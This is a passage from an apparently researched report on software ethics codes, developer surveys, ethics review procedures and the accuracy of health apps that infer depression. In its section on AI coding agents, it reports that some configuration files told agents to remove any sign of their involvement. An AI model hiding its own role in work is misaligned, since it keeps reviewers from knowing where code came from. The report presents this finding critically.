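Researchers in business ethics have studied codes for longer, with mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies, from 1979 to 2003, in which people made fewer unethical decisions when there was a code, and two from the 1990s that found no significant effect. They borrowed the design of their own study from one of those two, by Cleek and Leonard.

The count of six positive results to two null results is not reliable. Studies that find an effect are usually easier to publish, and a small study that finds none may have missed a real one, as the study of developers may have. Still, the six positive results are a reason not to treat the ACM experiment as conclusive about codes in general.

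The business results may also not apply to software. An employer can dismiss people who break its code, but the ACM is a society that most developers never join. McNamara and colleagues narrowed this difference by placing the ACM code inside a fictional company, but they mention no penalty for breaking it.

Harrington (1996) found that codes of conduct had little effect on whether information systems employees would misuse computers, for example by breaking into systems or writing viruses. A tendency to deny responsibility had a larger effect. This is worrying for health apps because responsibility is easy to deny when one team designs the data collection, another writes the code, and an advertising company uses the data.

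### Developers' power to act

Some of the engineers at Volkswagen raised concerns with management, which went ahead anyway, and the engineers did not go to the authorities. Better ethical judgment wouldn't have helped much, since they had already judged correctly. Vignettes miss this problem because the participant makes the decision.

In *Who Speaks for Ethics?*, Olson, Fischer and colleagues (2025) surveyed 217 people who work in software in various countries. They defined an ethical concern as any practice, decision or feature that might harm users or society, and 123 respondents (57%) reported at least some concern about their employer's software. Of the 181 who answered a separate question, 38% had been asked to contribute to software they considered unethical.

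The researchers limited their questions about influence to the 123 respondents who had concerns. Of these, 61% felt that their employer valued their opinions on ethical issues. About 25% said they could rarely or never intervene when they noticed a problem, and 19% rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. Among those who answered a question about whether sharing their views influenced the product, 27% said it rarely or never did.

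Most respondents could intervene at least some of the time, which suggests engineers are less powerless than they are usually portrayed. People who spoke up more often also reported more influence, with a rank correlation of 0.585 (1 would be perfect agreement). Speaking up may work, or people may speak up mainly in companies that listen. If people speak up mainly in companies that listen, urging developers elsewhere to be braver would achieve little, and some of them might lose their jobs.

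The percentages are not reliable estimates for the whole profession. Olson and colleagues recruited through a website that pays people to take part in studies, and in the second round they sought more women and more people from poorer countries. White men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones each made up over a quarter of the sample. Women were more likely than men to feel valued, and Black respondents more likely than white ones, so a different mix would have produced different overall percentages. Race, sex and country overlapped so heavily that it is impossible to tell from the survey which of them mattered.

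The respondents described the kinds of problem that the codes cover. Of 164 coded comments, 42 concerned privacy, more than any other issue. Twelve of these were about sensitive information, such as health or financial data, and the risk of breaches. Eight described companies that encouraged teams to gather more user data than they disclosed, and five described sharing or selling data without consent. ACM's principle 1.6 already covers such conduct, so these developers seem to have recognised the violations but been unable to stop them.

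Business priorities made a difference too. Most respondents said that high quality came first when their company developed new features. Of the 22 who named deadlines instead, 14 said that this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 who named investors' expectations. These groups are small, but the result is plausible, and a young health app company is likely to face both pressures.

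Only about a third of respondents said it was always clear how their code would affect users. A developer who doesn't know where her code will be used can't meet the test that clause 1.03 of the 1999 code sets for approving software, whatever her values.

Widder and colleagues published research on engineers' ethical concerns in 2023. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), which Widder co-wrote, summarises it as finding that the engineers often lacked the power to deal with the problems they had identified. Their concerns were typically about how others would use the technology, over which they had limited influence, rather than about its design. Olson and colleagues give military applications, surveillance and manipulative advertising as examples from the same research.

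The two studies are compatible because they asked about different things. Olson and colleagues gave respondents a list of issues, such as privacy and accessibility, many of which a team can address while building a product. Widder and colleagues left "ethical concern" undefined, and people brought up matters that managers or governments decide.

Developers who object to a project can raise the concern privately with a manager, ask for a different project, or find colleagues who share the objection, according to advice reported in IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). One person quoted there points out that reassignment won't help someone who considers the company's entire business model unethical. It may not help users either, since another developer can build the same feature. Finding allies seems more useful because a manager can replace one objector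 more easily than a whole team.

### Students' job searches

The developers with the least power inside a company may have had some before they joined, when they could choose where to apply. Abdalla and colleagues surveyed 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States about their job searches. The survey has an advantage over vignettes because the respondents had actually applied to the companies they named.

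Respondents ranked what mattered to them in a job, with 1 as the most important. Considerations that respondents added themselves ranked last, with an average of 6.49.

| Consideration | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Pay | 2.31 |
| Professional development | 3.26 |
| Work-life balance | 3.38 |
| Location | 3.47 |
| Workplace culture | 4.09 |
| Ethical concerns | 5.01 |

Ethics came last among the six considerations, but a ranking doesn't show how much weight people give each one. Someone could rank ethics sixth because most employers seem acceptable to her, and still refuse to work for the worst. The follow-up questions are more informative. The survey compared each person's stated concerns with the companies they had applied to, and presented examples of troubling conduct where the two seemed to conflict. Only 55% of the people shown these examples said they were now less likely to apply.

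Among the others, some said that every large company does such things, or that someone else would take the job. Many were afraid of unemployment, and one said they would accept an internship "from Satan" to avoid homelessness. Those concerned about privacy often said that prestige, salary and career opportunities mattered more to them. Those concerned about harm to people's mental health tended to place the responsibility on users, lawmakers or society. Both attitudes would make it easier for a company to hire developers for a mood-tracking app whose data it sells.

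The respondents also underestimated one another's concern. While 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that invades people's privacy, only 1% thought their field as a whole felt that way. For harm to mental health, the figures were 23% and 6%. If these students carry the same beliefs into their jobs, each may keep quiet about a hidden data feed because she thinks nobody else on the team would mind. A code could help even if it changes no one's opinion, because a developer who knows that her colleagues have accepted it has some reason to expect their support. The ACM experiment didn't test this effect.

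Abdalla and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small to represent computer science students in general. They recruited unpaid volunteers by email and on Reddit, who may be more socially engaged than average. Students overall could therefore give ethics an even lower priority.

### Experiments on ethics teaching

Nearly all of these students attended universities that teach computing ethics in some form. The survey had no comparison group without that teaching, so it doesn't show that the teaching failed. Experiments could show whether such teaching changes decisions, but most have measured attitudes instead.

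Two studies by Horton and colleagues, which Abdalla and colleagues summarise, are the most informative. In 2022, Horton and colleagues added an ethics module to a technical course for first-year students. After the module, the students scored higher on a questionnaire about their interest in ethics and their confidence in dealing with ethical issues. In 2023 they found the same benefit, but several modules in one semester raised students' confidence no further than one did. Scores fell between semesters, and a new module restored them to the earlier level.

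If working developers respond as students do, the effect of a single university ethics course will have worn off long before they build a health app, and short, regular reminders would be a better use of the same hours. However, students who feel more confident about ethical issues may not handle them any better. An evaluation of Harvard's programme has a similar weakness. It found that 85% of students agreed a guest lecture had increased their interest in the moral issues it covered, but this is not evidence about their later conduct.

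Hedayati-Mehdiabadi (2022) came somewhat closer to observing decisions by giving students in a computing ethics course imaginary scenarios. On some questions, such as which privacy level an app should have by default, the great majority chose the most protective answer. Few mentioned the ethical theories they had studied. They may have absorbed the theories without naming them, but it seems more likely that they relied on common sense, which was good enough for the easy cases.

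Answers to scenarios may also depend on what people were doing just beforehand. In *Programming Tasks Impact Responses to Moral Dilemmas for Novice Programmers*, Singh, Ramaprasad and Ganju had people do a programming task and then consider the trolley problem, a choice between letting several people die and sacrificing one other person to save them. They argue that programming puts people in a deliberative, rule-based frame of mind that favours sacrificing one to save many. In their experiments, the task did affect the answers. This is a reason to be careful with questionnaires, since a developer deciding whether to log a user's location while writing code may reason differently from one filling in a survey at home.

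Padiyath, Guzdial and Ericson (2025) point out in *Development of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* that researchers also lack a common way to measure whether ethics teaching works. Without one, it is hard to compare courses or to find out whether students use what they learned in their jobs. They developed a questionnaire for this purpose that, like older ones, measures attitudes. They had experts review it but have yet to establish its statistical reliability.

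Unlike the older ones, their questionnaire covers power. It includes questions about whether students think they could argue for ethical practices at work and whether they expect organisations to respond. Padiyath and colleagues report that students often worry about being fired for speaking up, and that some therefore stop regarding ethics as part of their job. They treat such beliefs as an obstacle for teachers. But in the survey by Olson and colleagues, about a quarter of the people with concerns could rarely or never intervene, so a student who scores low on this part of the questionnaire may be judging her future employer accurately.

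## Procedures that turn principles into development steps

McNamara and colleagues showed developers the ACM code of ethics and could not detect any effect on the developers' choices. One possible reason is that a code doesn't specify when to stop and think, or what to do with the conclusion. Several procedures are meant to add those steps. In each, people answer questions about a project at a set point in the work, and most of the procedures produce something developers can act on, such as a requirement. Most published accounts were written by the people who designed the procedures, and they more often describe what teams discussed or wrote down than what the teams changed in a product.

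### ACM's CARE steps

ACM published a four-step method called CARE (consider, analyse, review, evaluate) with its 2018 code of ethics. To use CARE, a developer needs only the code of ethics and a description of a situation. ACM demonstrates the method with Quinn, the fictional medical researcher who wants outsiders to look for bugs in the source code of a tool that links genetic, clinical and social media records.

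| Step | Main questions | Answers in Quinn's case |
|---|---|---|
| Consider | Whom does the decision affect, and how? What else should we find out? | It affects the people in the records. Quinn should check the merged data against established measures of anonymity, and ask what other data someone could link to them. |
| Analyse | Whose rights are at stake? Which technical facts and principles matter most? | The team has a moral and almost certainly a legal duty to protect its research subjects. The principles on harm and privacy matter most. |
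| Review | What shaped the choices? What else could people have done? | The team should consult the ethics board first, and could give reviewers the code only on request. |
| Evaluate | Which actions supported or violated the code? Were they justified? | A public release is inadvisable. The team must fix the bug and tell the board and the subjects about the risks. |

The most serious problem appears only in the last step, under a principle that the analysis had not listed among the most relevant, so a team that stopped after the two most obvious principles would have missed it. The social media posts were public, but ACM concludes that the team had no reasonable grounds to believe it was authorised to use them in this way. Some people may have misunderstood their privacy settings, and even those who deliberately posted publicly would not have expected anyone to link their posts to genetic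 records. This objection applies to the whole study, which the ethics board had approved, not just to releasing the code.

ACM cites two cases to support its concern about linked data. In the late 1990s Latanya Sweeney showed that combining anonymised hospital records with public voter registrations could identify individual patients. In 2016 the Australian Department of Health published a data set that leaked private health records when someone linked it to a date of birth or to medical procedures.

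CARE produces a judgement, but it doesn't require a written record, set a deadline or name anyone who has to respond. Many of its questions are in the past tense, such as which actions "could have changed the outcomes", so it suits reviewing a finished decision better than planning a product. Because ACM invented Quinn's problem and the answer to it, the case shows how to use the method but isn't evidence that CARE has changed a product.

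### Ethical deliberation in agile teams

Gogoll and colleagues want developers to practise ethical reasoning as part of their ordinary work. Many software teams use agile methods, which means that they build a product in short cycles called sprints and revise their plans as they go. Ethical Deliberation in Agile Processes (EDAP) adds three steps to this routine. A team building a sleep tracker that listens for snoring might use them as follows:

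1. **Descriptive ethics.** The team lists the values at stake, using codes of ethics as one source. Here they might include the user's health and the privacy of anyone else in the bedroom.
2. **Normative ethics.** The team tests the proposed features against those values. Would it want every similar product to work this way? Do the benefits outweigh the costs, given what nobody can predict? What habits and attitudes would the product encourage or undermine?
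3. **Applied ethics.** The team chooses a solution that it can actually build. The app might detect snoring on the phone and store only the number of minutes, without keeping any sound.

The team starts with a feature that managers have already approved and ends with a design decision and the reasons for it. Two teams could go through all three steps and still weigh privacy differently, so EDAP doesn't remove underdetermination. But the team has to discuss the weights openly, which makes it harder for one developer to decide by instinct. The bigger limit is that the team works within a business model that managers have already chosen, which may include selling the snoring data.

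*Rethinking People Analytics With Inverse Transparency by Design* (2023) offers some evidence from a small trial, a three-month course in which 12 master's students built software for analysing employees' work. The development teams updated an EDAP report every two weeks, and the researchers found the method effective for getting them to reflect on their projects. The trial does not show that EDAP changed the software. The researchers had told the students to let employees see every use of their data, so the students would have built that privacy feature anyway. No team worked without EDAP for comparison.

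The researchers had also set aside time for the students. *Towards Equitable Agile Research and Development of AI and Robotics* (2024) praises EDAP but argues that it assumes organisations are more capable than they are, and that most can't yet meet even the obligations they have set themselves. A company that regularly misses its own privacy targets is unlikely to keep an hour free for ethical discussion when a release is late.

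The form of a team's conclusions may also affect whether anyone uses them. *Epistemic Trust as a Mechanism for Ethics Integration* (2026) draws on 70 workshops that used another method, moral imagination. In one case, the formal outputs went unused, but the team's presentation and internal website interested neighbouring teams and kept the discussion going. That has some value, but it falls short of changing the product.

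### Ethical user stories

Agile teams usually describe what they plan to build in user stories, short statements of the form "as a [user], I want to [capability], so that [receive benefit]". They keep the stories in a backlog, a list of pending work, and choose some for each sprint. An ethical user story puts a principle into the same form. For a cycle tracker, it might be "As a user, I want to delete all my records, so that nobody can misuse them later." This turns the principle into a task that a developer can finish and a tester can check.

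Teams can use sets of cards to find such stories. *ECCOLA* (2020) describes a set for AI systems. In each cycle, the team picks the cards that seem relevant and discusses the questions on them. The product owner, who sets the team's priorities, then turns the answers into stories. *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) counts 21 ECCOLA cards under eight themes and mentions another set of 25. It describes ethical stories as easy to trace back to a principle and forward to the code, but difficult to use on larger projects.

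Teams can cherry-pick the cards, because they decide which ones are relevant and also want to finish on time. User stories about ethics can also get stuck in the backlog. *Implementation of Ethically Aligned Design with Ethical User stories* (2021), which applies the method to passenger flow in a terminal, notes that teams usually build the stories most valuable to the customer first. If an app earns its money from advertisers, a story about deleting records may stay near the bottom of the backlog for years.

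The user story format also fits some principles badly. Each story begins with a user, but a mood diary may describe a partner who has never used the app. A team also finishes a story once, but any later feature could undo that work. If someone adds a backup system six months after the team finished the deletion story, deleted records may survive in the backup while the backlog still shows the story as done. Evidence that such stories work would therefore have to come from the finished software, some time after release.

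### Tracing values into requirements with IEEE 7000

The IEEE 7000 standard is a more formal way of doing this. It came out of a five-year project that the IEEE Computer Society set up in 2016, and Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000™*, describe the method behind it as a step-by-step process that combines risk management with systems and software engineering. In outline, it works like this:

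1. The team describes the planned system, its setting and everyone it may affect.
2. With those people or their representatives, the team uses ethical theories to explore what the system could do for them or to them. It then ranks the values that emerge.
3. The team divides each value into more specific qualities and writes requirements for them.
4. Engineers design the system to meet the requirements, with more precautions where the risk is greater, and keep a record of which value each requirement serves.

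Suppose a team developing a sleep tracker identifies privacy as a value. One quality of privacy is that other people in the home can't read the user's reports. The requirement might be that the app locks after one minute and asks for a fingerprint or a code, which a tester can verify. If a manager later proposes removing the lock because it annoys people, the team can check the record to see why they added it. They can also use the record to find any value that has no requirement.

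However, tracing a requirement to a value doesn't prove that the requirement does enough to support that value. The lock protects the user from her flatmates but not from the company, and a team with a neat record could think it had dealt with privacy. The process also takes a lot of work. *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020) derives 14 methodological requirements and 20 recommendations for companies applying the method, which may be too many for an app company with five employees.

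The method's developers tested it in four case studies and use one of them, with a telemedicine start-up, as a proof of concept. That case can show that a company is able to follow the process, but to show that the process improved the product, researchers would need to know what the start-up would have built without it.

### Problems that nobody in the meeting recognises

Value-based engineering extends an older method, value-sensitive design, which starts with values and works down to features. *The Ethical Knowledge Gap* (Gogoll, 2026) argues that this direction misses problems that start as technical details. For instance, a developer may know that a cache (a store of temporary copies) keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, but consider this a performance issue.

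Gogoll, who helped to develop EDAP, describes three obstacles. Knowledge is split between developers, who know how the system behaves, and others, who know who will use it and what could hurt those users. Developers often don't recognise the ethical significance of what they know. When they do raise a concern, colleagues may discount it because ethics isn't a developer's job.

An imaginary insurance company illustrates all three. Its software uses customers' addresses to look up statistics about their neighbourhoods, then sets prices using those statistics, which closely track race and income. The engineer sees a feature that improves predictions. If she notices the link to race and income and objects, her manager may ask her to measure the problem or refer it to the lawyers, who don't understand the feature and advise everyone to "proceed with caution", so nothing changes.

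Gogoll measures the gap for a decision as G = 1 − U/R, where R is the number of ethically relevant connections between technical facts and facts about people, and U is the number of those connections that influence the decision. In a made-up example, a decision has ten such connections. Someone in the company has the facts needed to see six of them, people recognise three, and one influences the decision, so G = 1 − 1/10 = 0.9.

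Gogoll concludes that no single measure can close the gap. The example supports this, but also shows that one measure can narrow it. If training enabled people to recognise all six visible connections, but managers still acted on a third of what they heard, two connections would influence the decision and the gap would fall to 0.8. If managers instead acted on everything people already recognise, it would fall to 0.7. These numbers are only illustrative, but a company whose developers already raise good concerns should probably get its managers to act on them before it buys more ethics training.

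By this argument, the procedures described so far also have a weakness. Meeting together can combine knowledge scattered across the team, but the engineer won't mention the cache if she thinks of it as a way to improve speed and believes the meeting is about values. A facilitator could ask a more concrete question, such as where copies of the data remain after a user presses "delete".

### Data protection impact assessments

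These procedures are voluntary unless an employer or a contract requires them, but a data protection impact assessment can be a legal duty. According to the UK Government, an organisation must carry one out before it processes personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. Large-scale use of health data is a standard example.

The organisation describes what data it will use and why, and considers whether it needs all of it. It then identifies the risks to the people the data is about and the measures that would reduce them. If a high risk would remain, European and British law require the organisation to consult the regulator before it starts. A team planning to upload recordings of people sleeping might find that it could avoid most of the risk by analysing the sound on the phone instead.

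A team can easily change its design in response to an assessment while the design is still a plan, but a team that has already built the upload system has a strong reason to describe it as necessary. The organisation also makes the first judgement of how serious the risks are. Publishing the assessment is good practice rather than a general duty, so outsiders may never see the reasoning. Even a published assessment may not show whether it made any difference, unless the team records the design it planned before the assessment as well as the one it built.

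### British self-assessment tools

The self-assessment tool that accompanies the UK government's 2025 framework covers more than data protection. Teams working on data or AI projects use it to record information about the project and identify risks and possible effects. The government recommends keeping the completed tool with the project's other documents, as a record of decisions over the project's life. Colleagues can then find out why the team made a choice, even if the people who made it have left.

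The tool depends on project teams answering honestly about their own work. In its announcement, the UK Government promises more user testing but doesn't mention any project that changed because of the tool. Officials had already sought this kind of evidence with the template for the 2020 version, *Data Ethics Framework: capture your work*, which invited teams to send in their answers so that officials could collect case studies and measure the framework's impact.

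The UK Ministry of Justice's *How to assess whether your service is ethical* (2025) describes a more structured review, which the ministry's designers adapted from a Spotify tool. It starts with a list of physical, emotional and societal harms. For each one, the team writes down how its service could cause that harm, scores the likelihood and its level of concern, and calculates an overall risk. The team then records actions, such as investigating the problem further. The designers adjusted the scoring to prevent neutral results, so a team can't avoid a decision by choosing the middle of the scale.

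The ministry tried the review with several teams and found it useful for "surfacing risks and guiding design decisions". This is the most direct claim that any of the British tools affected design, but the ministry doesn't name a decision that the review changed.

### The SAFE-D workshops

The Ministry of Justice also has a longer procedure for AI and data science, developed with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for those fields. Its SAFE-D principles are sustainability, accountability, fairness, explainability and data responsibility. The institute's *Introduction to the MOJ AI and Data Science Ethics Framework (text only)* (2025) divides a project into design, development and deployment, with a workshop and a set of questions for each phase.

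The Alan Turing Institute's *Design Phase Activity Booklet (text only)* (2025) gives instructions for the first workshop, which lasts 60 to 90 minutes:

1. **Identify.** Each person spends 5 to 10 minutes writing down possible risks under the five principles. The group then spends 10 minutes sorting them into themes.
2. **Weigh.** The group ranks the principles from 1 to 5 in 10 to 20 minutes and records its reasons.
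3. **Specify.** The group decides what each principle means for this project and agrees on a short objective for it.

Afterwards the team completes a "litmus test" of 17 questions, such as whether the system will work equally well for all groups of people. The team gives evidence for its answers and can discuss them with the ministry's data ethics staff. During planning, it can also set "red lines" for when nobody should use the system and what kinds of data the system must not use.

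SAFE-D is unusual in making specification an explicit task, but a 60-minute workshop leaves little time for it. If the first two steps take as long as the booklet suggests, 20 minutes remain for five objectives, or four minutes each. Teams should probably spread the work over several sessions, which the booklet allows.

The ranking is more of a problem. Teams rank principles by considering which are critical to the project's success and "align closely with its objectives". This could put a principle that conflicts with those objectives at the bottom of the list, even though it may be the one that most needs attention. A ranking also doesn't determine how much of one principle to give up for a large gain in another, so the red lines, which set limits, are more useful for trade-offs.

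The Ministry of Justice has tried the framework on a few projects. Its *Principles to Practice* (2025) describes how the framework was used on the Violence in Prisons Estimator, which estimates how many violent incidents each prisoner risks being involved in over the next year. The project's lead data scientist says the reviews allowed the team to reassure its partners and plan how to monitor the tool. Monitoring could be valuable if it leads someone to correct bad estimates. But the ministry reports no change to the estimator itself, and reassurance mainly benefits people who already wanted to use it.

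### Instructions to AI coding agents

All the procedures above assume that people make the decisions, but AI coding agents, which can write, test and change software with some independence, now make some of them. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent asked to add a feature also decides how long the feature keeps users' data and whether personal details end up in the logs. If a developer then approves the change without noticing these choices, perhaps nobody has made them deliberately.

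Developers direct these agents partly through configuration files. A context file contains instructions for a whole project, and a "skill" explains how to do a particular task. Both are mostly ordinary prose, so a developer can write a principle into them. A "hook" instead runs a command automatically at a set point, such as before the agent saves a change.

*Operationalizing Ethics for AI Agents* (2026) took a first look at 25 projects and found a few instructions on fairness, accessibility and sustainability. In *Ethics by Configuration* (2026), Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues then examined 40,079 configuration files from 8,893 public repositories (online stores of a project's code). They used two language models to look for statements matching Australia's eight AI ethics principles, and checked the results against human judgements. They found such statements in 39.4% of the files and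 61.5% of the repositories. The models missed some statements and wrongly flagged others, and correcting for this with the published error rates gives about 38% of files.

| Principle | Share of files | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | 20.6% | Get a person's approval before going ahead |
| Transparency | 16.0% | Explain changes and report failures honestly |
| Privacy and security | 15.1% | Keep passwords and access keys out of the code |
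| Reliability and safety | 14.4% | Avoid damage and check the work |
| Fairness | 5.6% | Make text translatable and screens accessible |
| Contestability | 1.2% | Let people challenge or reverse the agent's decisions |
| Human-centred values | 1.2% | Leave the thinking and the writing style to people |
| Wellbeing | 0.6% | Don't overburden the project's volunteers |

These instructions are much more specific than the principles behind them, which partly addresses the complaint that principles are too abstract to use. But they are also narrower. Most of the instructions on protecting sensitive data are about the developers' passwords and keys, whereas the ACM code is mainly about the people the data describe. None of the 93 files on fairness that the researchers read closely mentioned discrimination. A health app could follow typical instructions like these and still send its users' diagnoses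 to an advertiser.

Gao and colleagues also recorded whom the instructions mention. Developers, maintainers or other members of the project's community appeared in 57% of the samples, and end users or society in only 20%. This may understate the concern for users, who can benefit from instructions that don't mention them. Some focus on the project's community is also expected, because configuration files exist to guide work inside a project. And many of the statements may be ordinary good engineering that happens to match a principle, such as a ban on putting passwords in the code.

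Human approval is the most common safeguard, but it may be weak. Of 95 files on accountability, 57 required approval before the agent acted and only 15 required a person to review its output. A developer who approves a plan to "add usage statistics" may not realise that the code records every mood entry. Some developers also use the files to reduce openness. In six of 15 files about crediting AI for its work, they told the agent to leave out or remove any sign of its involvement.

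The study examined only the files, so it doesn't show whether agents obey the instructions. An agent reads its instructions along with much other text, some of which may contradict or override them. Hooks and permission settings can enforce a rule more directly, but they and similar files make up only 1.4% of the files with ethics-related statements. This figure may be an underestimate, since a hook can enforce a rule without describing it in words.

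Cheong and colleagues advise teams to pair written instructions with checks, decide which choices an agent must refer to a person, and keep the agent's changes small enough for someone to review properly. Teams should also record who approved what. For a mood diary, an instruction might be to keep users' entries out of the logs. To check this, the team could submit an entry containing an unusual word, search the logs for that word, and block any release in which it appears. The same check would work equally well on code written by a person.

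### Whether checklists replace judgement

Gogoll and colleagues object to reducing ethics to a list of requirements. They call ethical reflection "a skill rather than a checklist", and people have to learn and practise it. No list can anticipate every product, and a team that has ticked every box may stop looking for problems. This risk is greatest when the people who fill in the checklist also approve it and want to release the product.

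Gogoll's later article contains part of a good reply to this. It cites research by Madaio and colleagues, who found that work on fairness in AI organisations often depends on a few motivated individuals. The work lasts only when the organisation supports it, for example with checklists and routines. Without that support, a developer who cares about privacy may protect users well, but the protection may end when she changes jobs. Madaio and colleagues also warned, as Gao and colleagues note, that following a list can replace the broader concern behind it, so the same research supports both sides to some extent.

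The two approaches are also more alike than the objection implies. EDAP's normative step is a list of questions, and a checklist can include a question that has no simple answer. The designers at the Ministry of Justice recommend using their list of harms together with consequence scanning, a method with open questions, because the list reminds people of known harms and the open questions may reveal new ones.

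Checklists suit matters that a team has already decided but could forget under pressure, such as whether deleted records have also been removed from the backups. Deciding whether an app should record sound at all takes judgement, and a yes-or-no question would hide most of the difficulty. A form can still require the team to record which alternatives it rejected and who made the decision. It helps if that person has the authority to delay the release, but none of the 17 questions in the SAFE-D litmus test covers this.

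## What health apps record, infer and pass on

A team can discuss the risks of a health app only if it knows where the app's data go, and developers don't always know. In *What's On Your Mind?*, Georgiou, Lu and colleagues (2026) audited 25 Android apps for therapy, mood and emotional support. One of them, Limbic, declared access to the phone's microphone, which its privacy policy didn't mention. The company replied that the app never uses the microphone. The permission had come in with a software development kit (SDK), ready-made code from another company that developers build into an app. An SDK may send data back to the company that made it.

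### From the user to the recipient

In a typical cycle tracker, data pass through five steps:

1. **The user enters data.** She records the dates of her periods, her symptoms and perhaps whether she has had sex. Some health apps ask sensitive questions before people have decided to use them. Of the 20 mental health apps that Georgiou and colleagues could use fully, nine asked about the user's mental health before she had created an account.
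2. **Sensors add data without any action by her.** A phone can record movement, location and when the screen is on. The Fitbit wristbands behind *EmoPhone* (2026), a data set for research on emotion, recorded steps every minute and heart rate every second, which makes up to 86,400 heart readings a day.
3. **Software computes new data from both.** It might predict ovulation from past dates and resting heart rate, or infer a probable pregnancy from a missed period and nausea.
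4. **The app sends data out.** Some go to the company's own servers. SDKs send others to the companies that wrote them, which count users, report crashes or sell advertisements. An SDK has the same access to a user's data as the app around it, as *A Qualitative Analysis Framework for mHealth Privacy Practices* (2024) points out.
5. **Other organisations receive the data.** They include hosting companies, analytics firms, advertising networks, AI providers and the makers of other apps. Google, for example, offers developers one hub that stores health data on the phone and another that exchanges them through the cloud.

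Auditors can usually observe only the first transfer of data off the phone. If the company's server later forwards a record to an advertiser, that transfer doesn't show up on the phone, so audits of phone traffic give only a minimum estimate of how much data is shared.

The mix of data depends on the kind of app:

| | Mood diary or cycle tracker | Sleep or activity wearable | Chatbot for emotional support |
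|---|---|---|---|
| What the user provides | Moods, symptoms, dates, medicines | Age, weight, goals | Whole conversations |
| What the device records by itself | When and how often she makes entries | Heart rate, movement, sometimes location | When she writes, how often and how much |
| What software might infer | Ovulation, pregnancy, a worsening mood | Sleep quality, fitness, illness | Distress, a diagnosis, suicidal thoughts |

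### Estimating mental state from phone use

*Distinguishing Common Digital Phenotyping and Self-Report Parameters for Monitoring and Predicting Depression* defines digital phenotyping roughly as continuously measuring a person's behaviour and some aspects of her body through her own phone and wearable devices. Researchers often use it to estimate whether someone is depressed. According to *Harnessing Digital Phenotyping for Early Self-Detection of Psychological Distress*, the signals they have tried include location, light, phone unlocks, call logs, keyboard activity and app use.

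Researchers usually start by collecting these signals from volunteers for days or weeks. They turn the signals into features, such as hours spent at home or the regularity of bedtimes. The volunteers also see a clinician or fill in a depression questionnaire, and the researchers train a model to find which features go with which result. The approach is plausible because people who are depressed may go out less and sleep badly, although people with a newborn baby or a broken leg may do the same.

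Two numbers describe how well such a model works. Sensitivity is the share of people with depression whom it flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression whom it does not flag.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined 16 studies in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* and found an average sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 93%. However, 11 of the 16 studies used the same public data set, and most of those 11 used data from the same 55 people. Several studies cut these people's recordings into thousands of samples. If samples from one person end up in both the training data and the test data, a model can score well by recognising the person rather than the depression. All the figures also come from internal validation, in which researchers test a model on data from the same source they used to build it.

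Predicting when someone will have a depressive episode is harder. Liu and colleagues found that such predictions had a sensitivity of 86% but a specificity of only 65%, based on three sets of results.

Other reviews found similar problems. In *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025) examined 42 studies. The median study had about 60 participants, 19 studies collected data for a week or less, and only one tested its model on an outside group. In *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction*, Amin, Schreynemackers and colleagues (2025) found nine studies that had followed diagnosed patients for at least 12 weeks, four of which reported accuracies of 81% to 91%. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data* covers ten studies of people during pregnancy or after birth, none of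 which tested a model on an independent group.

Performance tends to drop sharply when researchers do run that test. *PULSE* (2026) describes GLOBEM, a benchmark of 18 algorithms on four data sets. Many results were close to guessing when an algorithm had to detect depression in a data set it had not been trained on. *OAK-Mind* (2026) cites another study in which predictions from location data were much worse in a large, mixed sample than in a small group of students. One likely reason is that the same behaviour can mean different things for different people. A student who stays in her room all week may be unwell, while a programmer who does so may work from home. Models that learn one person's or one country's habits seem to do better, but they need more data about each user.

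Even what users deliberately record can be a poor guide to their mental health. *When Users Log Mood After Assessment* compared mood entries with depression questionnaires for 4,236 users of a Saudi mental health platform. In random pairs of one user who screened positive for depression and one who did not, the user who screened positive had the larger share of negative entries about 62% of the time, where chance alone would give 50%.

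In a larger study, researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles and Apple collected up to a year of iPhone and Apple Watch data from 4,539 people. Douglas, Congdon and colleagues (2026) describe the project in *The Digital Mental Health Study assessed feasibility of large-scale digital sensing*, but leave the analysis of how the sensor data relate to depression to later papers. They write that the usefulness of digital phenotyping "has not yet been convincingly demonstrated". A company that adds a digital phenotyping model to its app should therefore expect it to perform worse than its published results, at least until someone has tested it on that app's users.

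### Why most of the people flagged may be healthy

A model can be fairly accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an app has 1,000 users, 10% of whom are depressed, and its model has a sensitivity and a specificity of 80%. The model would flag 80 users who are depressed and 180 who are not. Earlier studies listed in *A Fast and Minimal System to Identify Depression Using Smartphones* (2025) report sensitivities of 64% to 91%, so 80% is a reasonable assumption for sensitivity.

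| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Not depressed | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 people flagged (31%) are depressed. The share is low because the model misclassifies a fifth of each group and the healthy group is nine times as large. In general, if *p* is the share of users who are depressed, *s* the sensitivity and *c* the specificity, the share of flagged people who are depressed is *ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

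Better models raise the share. It would be 59% with the averages that Liu and colleagues found for detecting depression, and 21% with their averages for predicting episodes. They give a higher figure for detection, 76%, but it assumes that 20% of people are depressed.

The share of warnings that are correct also depends heavily on who uses the app. On the Saudi platform, 81% of the users in the comparison had screened positive for depression. In a group like this, the model with 80% sensitivity and specificity would be correct for about 95% of the people it flagged. A company that tests its model on patients and then releases it to the general public could greatly overestimate how often its warnings are correct.

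The harm from these errors depends on how the results are used. If the app offers everyone it flags a short questionnaire, 180 healthy people lose a few minutes, but if the company shares the flags with an insurer, those people may pay higher premiums for an illness they don't have. The 20 depressed people whom the model missed may be wrongly reassured because the app didn't flag them.

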